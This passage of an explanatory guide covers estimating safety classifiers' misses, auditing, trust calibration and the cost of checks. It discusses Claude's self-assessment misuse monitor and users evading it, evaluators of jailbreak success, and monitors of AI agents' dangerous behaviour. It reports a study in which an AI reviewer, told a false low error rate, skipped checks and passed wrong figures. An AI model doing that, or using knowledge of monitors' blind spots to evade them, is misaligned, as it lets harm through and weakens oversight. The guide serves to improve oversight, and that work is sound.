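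Some of those hidden cancers will appear at later screenings. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding them is not clearly a benefit. Later outcomes are therefore a good measure of the harm patients suffer from misses during the follow-up period, but a poor measure of total misses, because they leave out those that cause no trouble before it ends.

Messaging services have no such follow-up. They might learn of a few misses years later from a police investigation, but those would be an unrepresentative sample.

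### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can help when no later outcome is available. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch carries the mark. The method, *capture and recapture*, also works for harmful cases:

estimated harmful cases = cases found by A × cases found by B / cases found by both

Suppose the classifier flags 800 harmful messages, and user reports lead moderators to 300, of which the classifier had flagged 240. The estimated total is 800 × 300 / 240, or 1,000 harmful messages. The classifier and the users together found 860, so both missed about 140.

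The formula assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but they often aren't. If users mostly notice the same blatant messages as the classifier, the overlap might be 290 instead of 240. The estimate would then be 828 harmful messages, and the classifier's recall would appear to be 97%. The method can be checked against Anthropic's planted commands, because their total is known. The formula would have estimated that the classifier missed 41, when it missed 116.

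Detectors can also overlap too little. If the service deletes flagged messages before anyone receives them, users can report only what the classifier missed. The overlap is then zero, so the formula gives an infinite estimate of the number of harmful messages. To use the method, the service would have to let a random share of flagged messages through, or have a second classifier examine every message before deleting any.

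Companies often make a similar comparison between a cheap detector and a better one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to judge its own conversations. After each reply, Anthropic uses a short extra instruction to ask Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude states the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence reason for its judgement. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the check has run on much of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and flags conversations for investigation without blocking them.

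Self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier. Capture-recapture methods use the same ratio to estimate recall, but the estimate is valid only if the stronger classifier's flags are all correct and the two detectors' errors are independent.

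Self-assessment's agreement with the stronger classifier can be far from its recall. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, all of them harmful, and misses another 500. If self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, the agreement is 78%. Its recall could be anywhere from 52% (780 of 1,500), if it misses all of the other 500, to 85% (1,280 of 1,500), if it catches them all.

True recall could be higher or lower than 78%. Both detectors are language models working from instructions, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other, which would make recall lower. But if some of the stronger classifier's flags were wrong, some of the misses counted against self-assessment may not be misses, and recall would be higher. The 94% figure for high-priority conversations has the same limits, since that set contains only conversations the stronger classifier flagged.

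The 1% false-alarm rate needs similar care if Anthropic also measured it against the stronger classifier, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment caught would then count as a false alarm. Such conversations seem to exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

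Those discoveries are strong evidence that the older methods missed cases, and are arguably more valuable than the agreement figures. They don't show how much misuse remains, because nobody has counted the harmful conversations that get past every method. Anthropic could estimate that number by having people review random samples of four groups: conversations flagged by both detectors, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The last group would be by far the largest and the hardest to sample well. It would include conversations from users who deliberately evade detection, and Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges self-assessment may miss some of these users.

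### When the reference labels are wrong

The person who audits passed cases must decide which ones are harmful, and that person can be wrong too. When misses are rare, even a few wrong labels can outnumber the real misses. Suppose an auditor correctly labels 99.9% of harmless messages. In a random sample of 3,000 passes, she will still label about 3 harmless messages as harmful, while the sample will contain only 0.6 real misses on average. Scaling up her count would give an estimate of nearly 1,200 misses instead of 200. A second person should therefore review every supposed miss before anyone scales up the count.

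Timm and colleagues used an automated evaluator, built on a small language model, to decide whether an AI model had given real help with a harmful request. To test the evaluator, five team members labelled 600 of the responses by hand. Its verdicts differed from these labels in 84 cases, apparently because it had missed 74 successful attacks and raised 10 false alarms.

Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses without seeing the first label or the evaluator's verdict. They decided that 16 of the 74 supposed misses were not successful attacks, and that 2 of the 10 supposed false alarms were successful attacks.

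| | First labels | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 260 | 246 |
| Of these, missed by the evaluator | 74 (28.5%) | 58 (23.6%) |
| Unsuccessful attacks | 340 | 354 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged by the evaluator | 10 (2.9%) | 8 (2.3%) |

The effect was greatest where successful attacks were rarest. According to the first labels, 5 of 100 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded and the evaluator had missed all five, a miss rate of 100%. The second review found that all five attacks had failed, so none of them was a miss.

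The reviewers rechecked only the responses on which the first labeller and the evaluator disagreed, a method medical statisticians call *discrepant analysis*. Because it can correct labels only in those cases, it nearly always makes the evaluator look better. Here, agreement rose from 86% to 89%. The reviewers did not recheck the other 516 responses, so they could not find any errors that the first labeller and the evaluator shared.

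Those hidden errors could matter. The labellers and the evaluator agreed that 330 attacks were unsuccessful. If both were wrong about 16 of these, or about 5%, the evaluator's misses would go back up to 74 and its miss rate to 28%. The second review overturned 21% of the labels it examined, although mistakes are probably less common where the human and the evaluator agreed. Timm and colleagues had a second person label a fifth of the 600 responses and found high agreement between labellers, but they used the second set only to measure consistency, not to correct labels. A blind review of a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements, would have revealed shared errors too.

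The 23.6% miss rate (58 misses out of 246 successful attacks) is also not adjusted for how the responses were chosen, which the weights used in a stratified audit would fix. Most successful attacks were on two models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose 400 responses from these models so that about half had been flagged by the evaluator. Of the 206 it had passed, 58 (28%) were successful attacks. If the evaluator flagged only 20% of all responses from the two models in ordinary testing, passes would be far more common than in the sample, and it would miss about 54% of successful attacks.

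## What helps people trust a classifier the right amount?

An operator that has counted its classifier's misses still has to get reviewers to act on the number. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system can do. Some researchers told people how reliable the system was, or trained them on it, before they used it. Others showed the system's confidence during use, explained its decisions or warned people who seemed to trust it too much. Some gave feedback afterwards.

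The results were mixed. None of the 96 studies took place in the field, only two concerned medicine, and far more of the laboratory studies recruited students than experts.

### More trust, less trust and better discrimination

An intervention can raise trust, lower it, or help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who can't tell which ones accepts 60 of its outputs at random.

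| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Reviewer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 44 |
| With more trust | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 |
| With less trust | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 56 |
| With better discrimination | 57 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 26 |

If the reviewer trusts the classifier more, she makes fewer mistakes in total, because this classifier is usually right, but she also accepts four more wrong outputs. If she trusts it less, she accepts fewer wrong outputs but rejects many more right ones. Only getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones reduces both kinds of mistake, so only that calibrates her trust in the individual case. A questionnaire about her general trust in the classifier might not detect this improvement, because she accepts 60 outputs both before and after it.

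Some interventions raise trust without giving people any information about the system's accuracy. In several of the reviewed studies, people trusted a system more when it seemed more human. Wischnewski and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, because a human-like voice or face doesn't make the system more reliable.

The most common measure of calibration in the review can't show whether people trust a system the right amount. Researchers compare how much people trust a reliable system and an unreliable one, and treat trust as calibrated if people trust the reliable one more. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but people expect 95% and 85%. They would pass this test while trusting the weaker system far too much. Correlating trust with reliability has the same weakness, because people can notice every change in reliability and still overestimate it throughout.

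Eighteen of the papers compared what people did with what they should have done. This comparison can show whether people trust a system too much or too little, although they may also rely on it just to save work.

### Stating error rates

The simplest intervention is to tell people how often the classifier is wrong. The moderators in the messaging example need to know that 7.4% of flags are right and that 1 in 4,946 passed messages is harmful, rather than the classifier's overall accuracy. These figures are easier to use than recall and the false-alarm rate, which moderators would have to combine with the base rate. Moderators who handle reported accounts would need figures calculated for those accounts.

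There is little evidence that this works. The review gives no result for stating the two figures separately, but it does describe a study in which people learned what a self-driving car could and couldn't do. Learning this reduced accidents among those with the less capable car, although their trust in it rose. Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment gives a reason for doubt, because students who knew that their aid's only errors were false alarms still did badly on their other task while it was silent.

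A false error rate can do a lot of harm. Lijo (2026) showed this in *Counting the Bandages*, with AI reviewers rather than people. One AI model drafted short briefs, each with nine financial figures about three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the drafts. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole draft took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost, and letting a wrong figure through counted as 10 hours lost.

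In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure.

| Error rate stated to the AI reviewer | Reviews that checked nothing | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat it as unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

If the 3% had been true, skipping the check would have been reasonable. A full check took 27 minutes, and the expected loss from skipping it would have been 3% of 600 minutes, or 18 minutes. At the true rate of 30%, the expected loss was 180 minutes. The AI reviewer corrected the error every time it opened a line that exposed it. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 reviews, it noted that nobody had verified the 3% and then checked nothing.

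Lijo warns that the results don't apply directly to people. They come from a small study of one model, whose instructions stated the consequences of each error.

People may resist a false reliability figure better if they can see how the system performs. In one study in the review, people given false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it and relied on what they observed. A moderator could correct a false claim about flags this way, but could correct one about misses only if the operator audited content the classifier had passed or planted test cases.

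### Showing confidence scores

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which flags to believe, provided that flags with higher scores are more likely to be correct. An overall error rate can't help with this because it is the same for every flag.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI system was really a script that answered half of the puzzles correctly.

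When the confidence label was a good guide, with right advice marked high confidence or wrong advice marked low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On puzzles where the label was misleading, it rose by only 2 points. Participants accepted wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence, and tended to reject right advice when it came with low confidence.

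Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels. The good and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may have varied in difficulty. But the results are strong evidence that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate.

Participants were also poor judges of the labels. On a four-point scale, they rated advice as clearly more useful when it came with high rather than low confidence (2.48 against 1.87), but only slightly more useful when the label was a good guide rather than misleading (2.21 against 2.09). An operator would therefore learn little about whether its scores were accurate by asking reviewers whether they found them helpful.

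Confidence displays helped in several of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, but in some they added to people's workload. In one study, people trusted the system too much when the display was unreliable. The review calls this a second layer of trust, because people have to judge the confidence score as well as the system.

If no one audits passed cases to check their scores, a label such as "99% safe" could reassure people about the very cases the classifier misses.

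### Explanations and extra detail

Explanations had mixed effects in the studies reviewed. Visual explanations improved calibration in one study, while explanations of single decisions made no difference in another. In a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. The review also discusses an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at finding and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

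An explanation is most likely to help if it gives the reviewer something to check. A gun detector can draw a box around an object it has flagged so that a guard can look at it, but it can't do this for a gun it has missed. At best, it can show the guard which parts of the scene it scanned.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display designed to help people check answers that an AI agent found by browsing the web. The standard display listed the agent's steps and showed screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a technology company judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display.

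| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 48 judgements with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements. The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display therefore saved time but did not help them catch more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed. The study is too small to give precise estimates, and the 95% interval for this rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

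The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence, because it repeated the agent's own claims. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a green tick. One participant accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly.

More detail can also make a checker too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations from another AI system. Each recommendation either met all of a user's criteria or failed one, and the models could always see the customer review that exposed the failure. The researchers varied how much checking the recommender claimed to have done and whether each review named its restaurant.

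When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the models wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations without an account of the recommender's work and 60% with a detailed one. The share of bad recommendations they accepted fell from 1.4% to 0. Their ability to tell good from bad, measured by d′, hardly changed (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it). The detailed account mainly made the models more likely to reject recommendations, like lowering a classifier's threshold.

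Whether the detailed account is worth using depends on how often the recommendations are bad. It adds 15 false alarms for each miss it prevents if half of them are bad, and about 1,500 if 1 in 100 is.

The results varied widely between models. One model rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed accounts. The rates for the two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review lowered false alarms for every model, by up to 32 percentage points. The names helped because the models could use them to check the recommender's claims, while a longer account only added more claims.

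Chen and colleagues did not test people or hide any of the evidence. A detailed account might still lead a checker to miss an error that takes some searching to find.

### Feedback and prompts

Feedback can help people use a good classifier better. In Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-inspection experiment, students gained much more from the more accurate aid when they learned the result of every decision. Other studies in the 2023 review also found benefits, but one found that feedback on either the person's or the system's performance made no difference.

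The review gives no separate result for feedback on past overrides, but the hospital drug warnings suggest that such feedback should report each type of warning separately. A doctor who learns only the average share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate may start to obey more warnings of every kind. If she learned the share for each type, she would know which warnings to take more seriously, such as those about kidney function.

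Another approach is to prompt people only when their behaviour suggests too much or too little trust. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested this with 70 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes at 24 points along a road. At each point, participants could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone's software.

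The software was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate test, people inspecting images by hand were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm, so the best choice was to use the software in good weather and inspect by hand in a storm. An indicator always showed all participants how reliable the software was. Some also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they had made the worse choice at two or more of the last three decision points.

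The table shows the share of points that participants inspected by hand. The weather changed after every eight points.

| Order of weather | Help | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Indicator and prompts | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator and prompts | 45% | 22% | 71% |

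When the weather first changed, only the participants who got prompts changed their behaviour significantly. Those who started in a storm eventually adjusted even without prompts, so prompts may mainly help people adjust sooner. Participants never saw the correct answers, so the method is promising for classifiers whose misses stay hidden.

The evidence is only suggestive. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but not for differences between groups. The largest difference between groups, 28% versus 50% in the first storm, is about twice its standard error. Even with prompts, participants in that storm left half of the inspections to software that did no better than chance.

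Prompts also work only if the system can identify when it is less reliable than a person. Bad weather is easy to detect. A weapon detector could similarly prompt a guard to watch the screens more closely after dark, if tests had shown that it misses more guns then. Such prompts can help the guard match trust to the conditions, but the detector can't alert the guard to a particular gun it has missed.

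### Publishing error rates

Reviewers and buyers can't use a classifier's error rates unless its maker or operator discloses them. One way to disclose them is in a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and most models on Hugging Face now have some documentation of this kind. François and colleagues, who include Mitchell, want child-safety classifiers to have it too.

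Their proposed cards would give error rates separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and for children of different ages, genders and skin tones. A platform could use these separate rates, but not an average, to identify the kinds of images its classifier does badly on and send more of them to human reviewers.

François and colleagues argue that without this information, teams set thresholds incorrectly and sometimes abandon useful tools. They base the claim about abandoned tools on their own experience and give no figures. They add that companies face little pressure to disclose how well their products work because there are so few makers and buyers.

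Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except small ones, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

But the article does not specify which errors to count or what to divide them by, so a service could publish an error rate that leaves out misses. The table compares four figures that the messaging service could publish, each calculated for 200 missed harmful messages and for 2,000. The flags are the same in both cases.

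| Published figure | With 200 misses | With 2,000 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.98% | 98.80% |
| Recall | 80% | 29% |

Only recall makes the difference obvious. An error rate based on successful appeals wouldn't reveal it.

Published figures often omit recall, including the European Commission's table of errors and the 72% reported for OpenAI's image classifier. A report that does give recall should also explain how the service looked for misses.

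The main argument against detailed reports is that they can help people avoid detection. Suppose a platform reports that its grooming classifier catches 90% of cases in one language and 40% in another. The platform now knows where it needs more reviewers, but offenders also know which language to use. If they switch to it, overall recall will fall below the published figure.

There is good reason not to publish every breakdown of a classifier's recall, because some could show offenders which cases get through. That risk is a weak reason to keep overall recall secret, since a single average doesn't show which cases those are. Secrecy also offers less protection if offenders can test the classifier by posting material and seeing what stays up.

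A platform could publish its classifier's overall recall and measurement method, but give the detailed breakdown only to regulators, independent auditors and vetted customers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for the largest platforms, which can remove information from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports if publishing it could create significant security weaknesses, but must send the complete reports to regulators.

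## How much checking is worth its cost?

Reviewers who know a classifier's error rates still have to decide whether to confirm a flag before acting on it and whether to check a pass before accepting it. A check is worth making only if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes.

### Confirming a flag

Even when acting on a flag is better than ignoring it, confirming it first may be better still. Confirmation helps when it stops someone from acting on a false alarm, but the reviewer may also clear a correct flag by mistake. Let q be the share of flags that are correct, F the harm from acting on a false one, L the harm from letting a harmful case through and c the cost of the check. If the reviewer cancels a share s of the false flags and wrongly clears a share m of the correct ones, confirming pays when:

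(1 − q) × s × F > c + q × m × L

In the messaging example, 7.4% of flags are correct. Suppose a check costs $5, and the reviewer cancels 95% of the false flags but also 20% of the correct ones. If letting a harmful message through costs $1,000, checking flags before acting on them saves money when acting on a false flag costs more than about $23. Hiding a message for an hour may cost less than that, but suspending someone's account probably costs more. If a harmful message costs $31,000 instead, the threshold rises to about $530, because the reviewer's mistakes cost more.

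The formula assumes that delaying a case to check it does no harm. For a gun alert, the right-hand side should also include the harm a real attacker could do during the delay.

### Checking a pass

A check of a passed case costs c whatever it finds. It prevents harm only if the case is a miss, which has probability p, and if the checker recognises it, which has probability d. If finding the miss avoids a loss of L, checking pays when:

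p × d × L > c

Suppose again that a check costs $5. At $40 an hour, that pays for seven and a half minutes, enough to read the conversation around a message. Suppose also that the checker recognises 80% of the misses she sees and that, as in the audit example, the 1% of passes with the highest scores contain half of the misses. The table shows how much a miss must cost for a check to be worth making.

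| Passes | Chance that a pass is a miss | Checking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 1 in 4,946 | $31,000 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 1 in 99 | $620 |
| All others | 1 in 9,793 | $61,000 |

Operators should use the separate figures rather than the average. If a miss costs $40,000, checking the highest-scoring 1% of passes would find 80 of the 200 misses for about $49,000. Checking all the other passes would find another 80 and prevent $3.2 million of harm, but it would raise the total cost to about $4.9 million. The operator should therefore stop after the first group, even though the average cost per miss found would make checking every pass look worthwhile.

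A quick check can be more cost-effective than a careful one, because cost-effectiveness depends on the ratio of a check's cost to the share of misses it catches. At $40 an hour, a ten-second skim costs 11 cents. If it caught only 40% of misses, skimming an average item the classifier passed would still be worthwhile once a miss cost more than about $1,400.

The rule also leaves out the checker's own false alarms. If she wrongly took action on 1 harmless message in 1,000, and each such mistake cost $500, every check would cost 50 cents more on average. That would add only 10% to the cost of a $5 check but would make the skim more than five times as expensive.

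### When recall is uncertain

The break-even figures depend on the number of misses, which is the quantity operators know least about. The next table holds the number of correct flags at 800 and varies the number of misses.

| Misses | Recall | Checking an average pass pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | $124,000 |
| 200 | 80% | $31,000 |
| 989 | 45% | $6,250 |
| 2,000 | 29% | $3,100 |

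An audit of 3,000 random passes that found no misses would be consistent with any of the first three rows, since its upper limit would be 989, assuming the auditors overlooked nothing. The operator still wouldn't know whether a miss has to cost $6,250 or $124,000 before checking pays.

When deciding on one pass, the operator should use the average of the possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the classifier misses 200 messages and a 10% chance that it misses 2,000. The weighted average is 380 misses, which lowers the break-even from $31,000 to about $16,300. A small chance that the classifier is very bad can therefore affect the decision more than the operator's best guess.

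### What an audit is worth

A random audit can be worth its cost even when no single check in it is, because the results show how large p is. Suppose a miss costs $10,000 and the operator has the beliefs just described. Checking every pass isn't worthwhile, because a miss would have to cost $16,300 for the checks to break even. But if the operator knew that the classifier had missed 2,000 messages, checking every pass would prevent $16 million of harm for $4.9 million.

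Suppose the operator first checks 3,000 random messages that the classifier passed, for $15,000. Those checks will prevent about $9,200 of harm on average, which is less than they cost, but they also provide evidence of how many messages the classifier misses. The checkers have an 86% chance of finding at least three misses in the sample if the classifier misses 2,000 messages, compared with about 1% if it misses 200.

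The operator could therefore check all the passes in the next million messages only if the audit finds three or more misses. Allowing for the times when the audit's result is misleading, that plan is worth about $900,000 on average, or 60 times the cost of the audit. This figure depends on the 10% chance, which is a guess, but the audit would be worth paying for even if the operator put the chance at 1%. At 1%, it would be better to wait for four misses, and that plan would be worth about $74,000.

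An audit can help the operator make a decision only if some result could change what the operator does. If a miss cost $1,000, checking every item the classifier passes would cost more than it saved, even with 2,000 misses. But the audit might still justify a lower threshold or a different classifier, so the operator should consider what else a bad result could change before ruling out an audit.

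The American food-assistance programme, SNAP, has random audits of this kind. As Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the federal government requires every state to review a random sample of cases. Auditors recheck the file, interview the household again and work out what it should have received. The reviews are used to calculate each state's official payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. They also supply the examples used to train statistical models to identify risky cases.

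### Which cases should people see?

Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and must decide which cases they should check. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a policy with two thresholds. The system decides the cases that score very high or very low, and people review those in between. If the scores are true probabilities, the reviewers make no mistakes, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a review is most valuable at a score of 50%, where the system would be wrong half the time. Reviews add less the further a score is from 50%.

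The two errors a safety classifier can make are seldom equally bad, and this affects which cases are most worth reviewing. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 99 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. A case with a 50% chance of harm is flagged, so the only possible error is a false alarm, and a perfect review is worth 0.5. At a 1% chance of harm, which is the flagging threshold here, flagging and passing both have an expected loss of 0.99, so a perfect review is worth 0.99. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on cases near the threshold, including those that narrowly passed.

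In their simulations, Muric and Minton found that lowering the lower threshold caught more true positives, while moving the upper threshold hardly changed that number. The second result follows directly from their formula, though they attribute it to the shape of their score distributions. A harmful case above the lower threshold counts as caught whether the system or a perfect reviewer decides it, so the upper threshold affects only the number of false alarms.

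Real reviewers are not perfect, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured what they add. They asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. An AI model, GPT-4o, had estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the estimates and judged 30 statements each. The researchers used the results to predict which designs would work best, then tested five designs on about 2,000 other people. These are the results in the 2026 version of the paper, with the AI's accuracy on its own for comparison:

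| Design | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
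| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having people review every statement with the AI's help took more work than any other assisted design and was less accurate than using the AI alone. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to copy its answer, but they didn't, mainly because they put too much weight on what they had found themselves. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided.

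People improved on the AI where it was unsure. The best design gave 16 more correct answers per 1,000 statements than the AI alone, and each extra correct answer took about 21 minutes of human time. Showing people the AI's estimate on those statements made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right statements to give them.

The probability thresholds in this experiment would be dangerous in a safety system. In the best design, the AI decided alone whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. That makes sense if calling a true statement false is as bad as calling a false one true. But an operator that accepted every case with less than a 33% chance of harm would let through many harmful cases. About 65% of the statements were true, so the experiment also gives no evidence about people who search for something rare.

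### Combining flags with a search for misses

Chohlas-Wood's study uses a simulation based on real records of SNAP payment errors to compare ways of combining AI flags with ordinary review. No AI system read the files. He assumes that a system would flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. He also assumes that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be correct. The system could not flag income that an applicant never reported, because that income leaves no trace in the file.

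He compares three ways to review cases before the state pays. In the first, reviewers check only the AI's flags. In the second, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest for errors. In the third, reviewers check the flags first and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

| Approach | States brought below a 6% error rate, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
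| Risk ranking only | 25 |
| Both | 26 |

(The 27 include the District of Columbia, the only one that the combined approach couldn't bring below 6%.)

Among the 25 that could reach the target either way, using the risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining the two. Much of that difference comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions about each kind of check. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, she takes 10 minutes to search one part of a file, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

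Flags are good value because checking them pays off even when the errors are small. At $40 an hour, checking a flag costs $3.33 and pays off if catching the error is worth more than about $5. A search costs $6.67. If 1 search in 10 covers a part of a file that contains an error, searching pays off only if catching the error is worth more than about $133. Under different assumptions, the combined approach was still cheaper than risk ranking in most states.

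The results of the AI-only approach depended much more on which errors the AI was assumed to be able to detect. Across those assumptions, it brought between 14 and 27 states below the limit, while the combined approach brought 25 to 27. In Massachusetts, reviewers who checked only the AI's flags soon ran out of errors that the AI could find, and the state stayed above the limit no matter how much more time they had.

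### Putting flags in order

When there are too many flags to review, the order of review matters. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that flag dangerous behaviour in the records of AI agents. Across four combinations of monitor and test set, between 39% and 58% of the flags were false.

The ranking is designed to put likely false alarms first. For each combination, it learns from 40 records that the monitor passed and someone verified as safe, along with flagged records whose true status is not provided. It then searches for flagged records that resemble the safe ones. Because the monitor passed all the safe examples but flagged the false alarms, the method adjusts for likely differences between the two groups.

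The researchers tested it on 510 flags, of which 239 were false. The figures for the new ranking are averages over three runs.

| Flags reviewed | False alarms expected in random order | False alarms found in order of the monitor's score | False alarms found with the new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 12.7 | 12 | 22.7 |
| 52 (10%) | 24.4 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 48.7 | 50 | 65 |

Among the flags, the monitors' own scores were no better than chance at identifying false alarms. The new ranking was much better at first, but its advantage faded quickly. About 84% of the first 27 flags were false alarms, compared with 54% of the last 52 and 47% of all flags. A team with time to review a fifth of its flags would get most of the benefit from the first few dozen.

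Whether false alarms should come first depends on what happens while a flag waits. If the monitor has already stopped the agent, clearing false alarms first lets the most blocked work resume. If nothing happens until a reviewer responds, the real alarms are more urgent, so the reviewer should start from the other end of the list. Neither order finds any misses, so the time that Yan and colleagues save improves safety only if reviewers spend some of it on real alarms or on cases the monitor passed.

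### Cheap filters and expensive ones

Another way to reduce the cost of checking is to settle the easy cases with a cheap check and use a better, more expensive one only for the rest. A system for privacy classification at Meta (2026) settles about 85% of its traffic with fixed rules and sends the other 15%, which is new or ambiguous, to a language model that costs roughly 400 times as much per item. If the rules cost 1 unit per item, using the model on everything would cost 400 units per item, while using the rules first costs an average of 1 + 15% × 400 = 61 units, about 85% less.

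The saving comes at the price of any mistakes the rules make on their 85%, because the better model never sees those items. In general, if a harmful case must get past a first filter before the second can examine it, then:

recall of both stages = share of harmful cases the first stage sends on × share of those that the second stage catches

The messaging service could filter its passes this way. Suppose a small AI model reads all 989,210 passes for 1 cent each, and people check the 1% it rates most suspicious. If that 1% contains half of the misses, the service would spend about $9,900 on the model and $49,500 on the people to find 80 misses, or about $740 per miss. Having people check every pass would cost about $31,000 per miss.

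The other 100 misses would never reach a person. The filter would also be a waste of money if it picked out the same messages as the classifier's own scores, which are already free. It has to use information that the classifier doesn't, such as the rest of the conversation.

Like the classifier, the small model needs audits of what it lets through. The service could set aside $5,000 to review 1,000 random passes that the small model had rejected, which would raise the total cost by less than a tenth.

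### Losses that the sum leaves out

L is the loss that a check avoids, so it depends on when the check happens. If an AI agent is about to delete a company's only copy of a database, a check beforehand avoids the whole loss, while a check the next morning avoids almost none of it, although it may prevent a repeat. Operators should therefore hold irreversible actions until someone has checked them, and can review reversible ones later.

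Expected loss is also the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million as for a certain loss of $10,000. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for an organisation that faces many small, separate risks, but not when one miss could close a hospital or kill someone, because there may be no later successes to offset the loss. A cautious operator can give such losses extra weight, but there is no formula for how much.

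A different problem arises when the people who pay for the checks don't bear the losses. Suppose a miss costs the messaging service $500 in complaints and costs the victim $50,000. The service would not check even its most suspicious passes, because checking those is worthwhile only if a miss costs it more than $620. Yet each $5 check in that group would prevent about $400 of harm if the victim's loss were counted.

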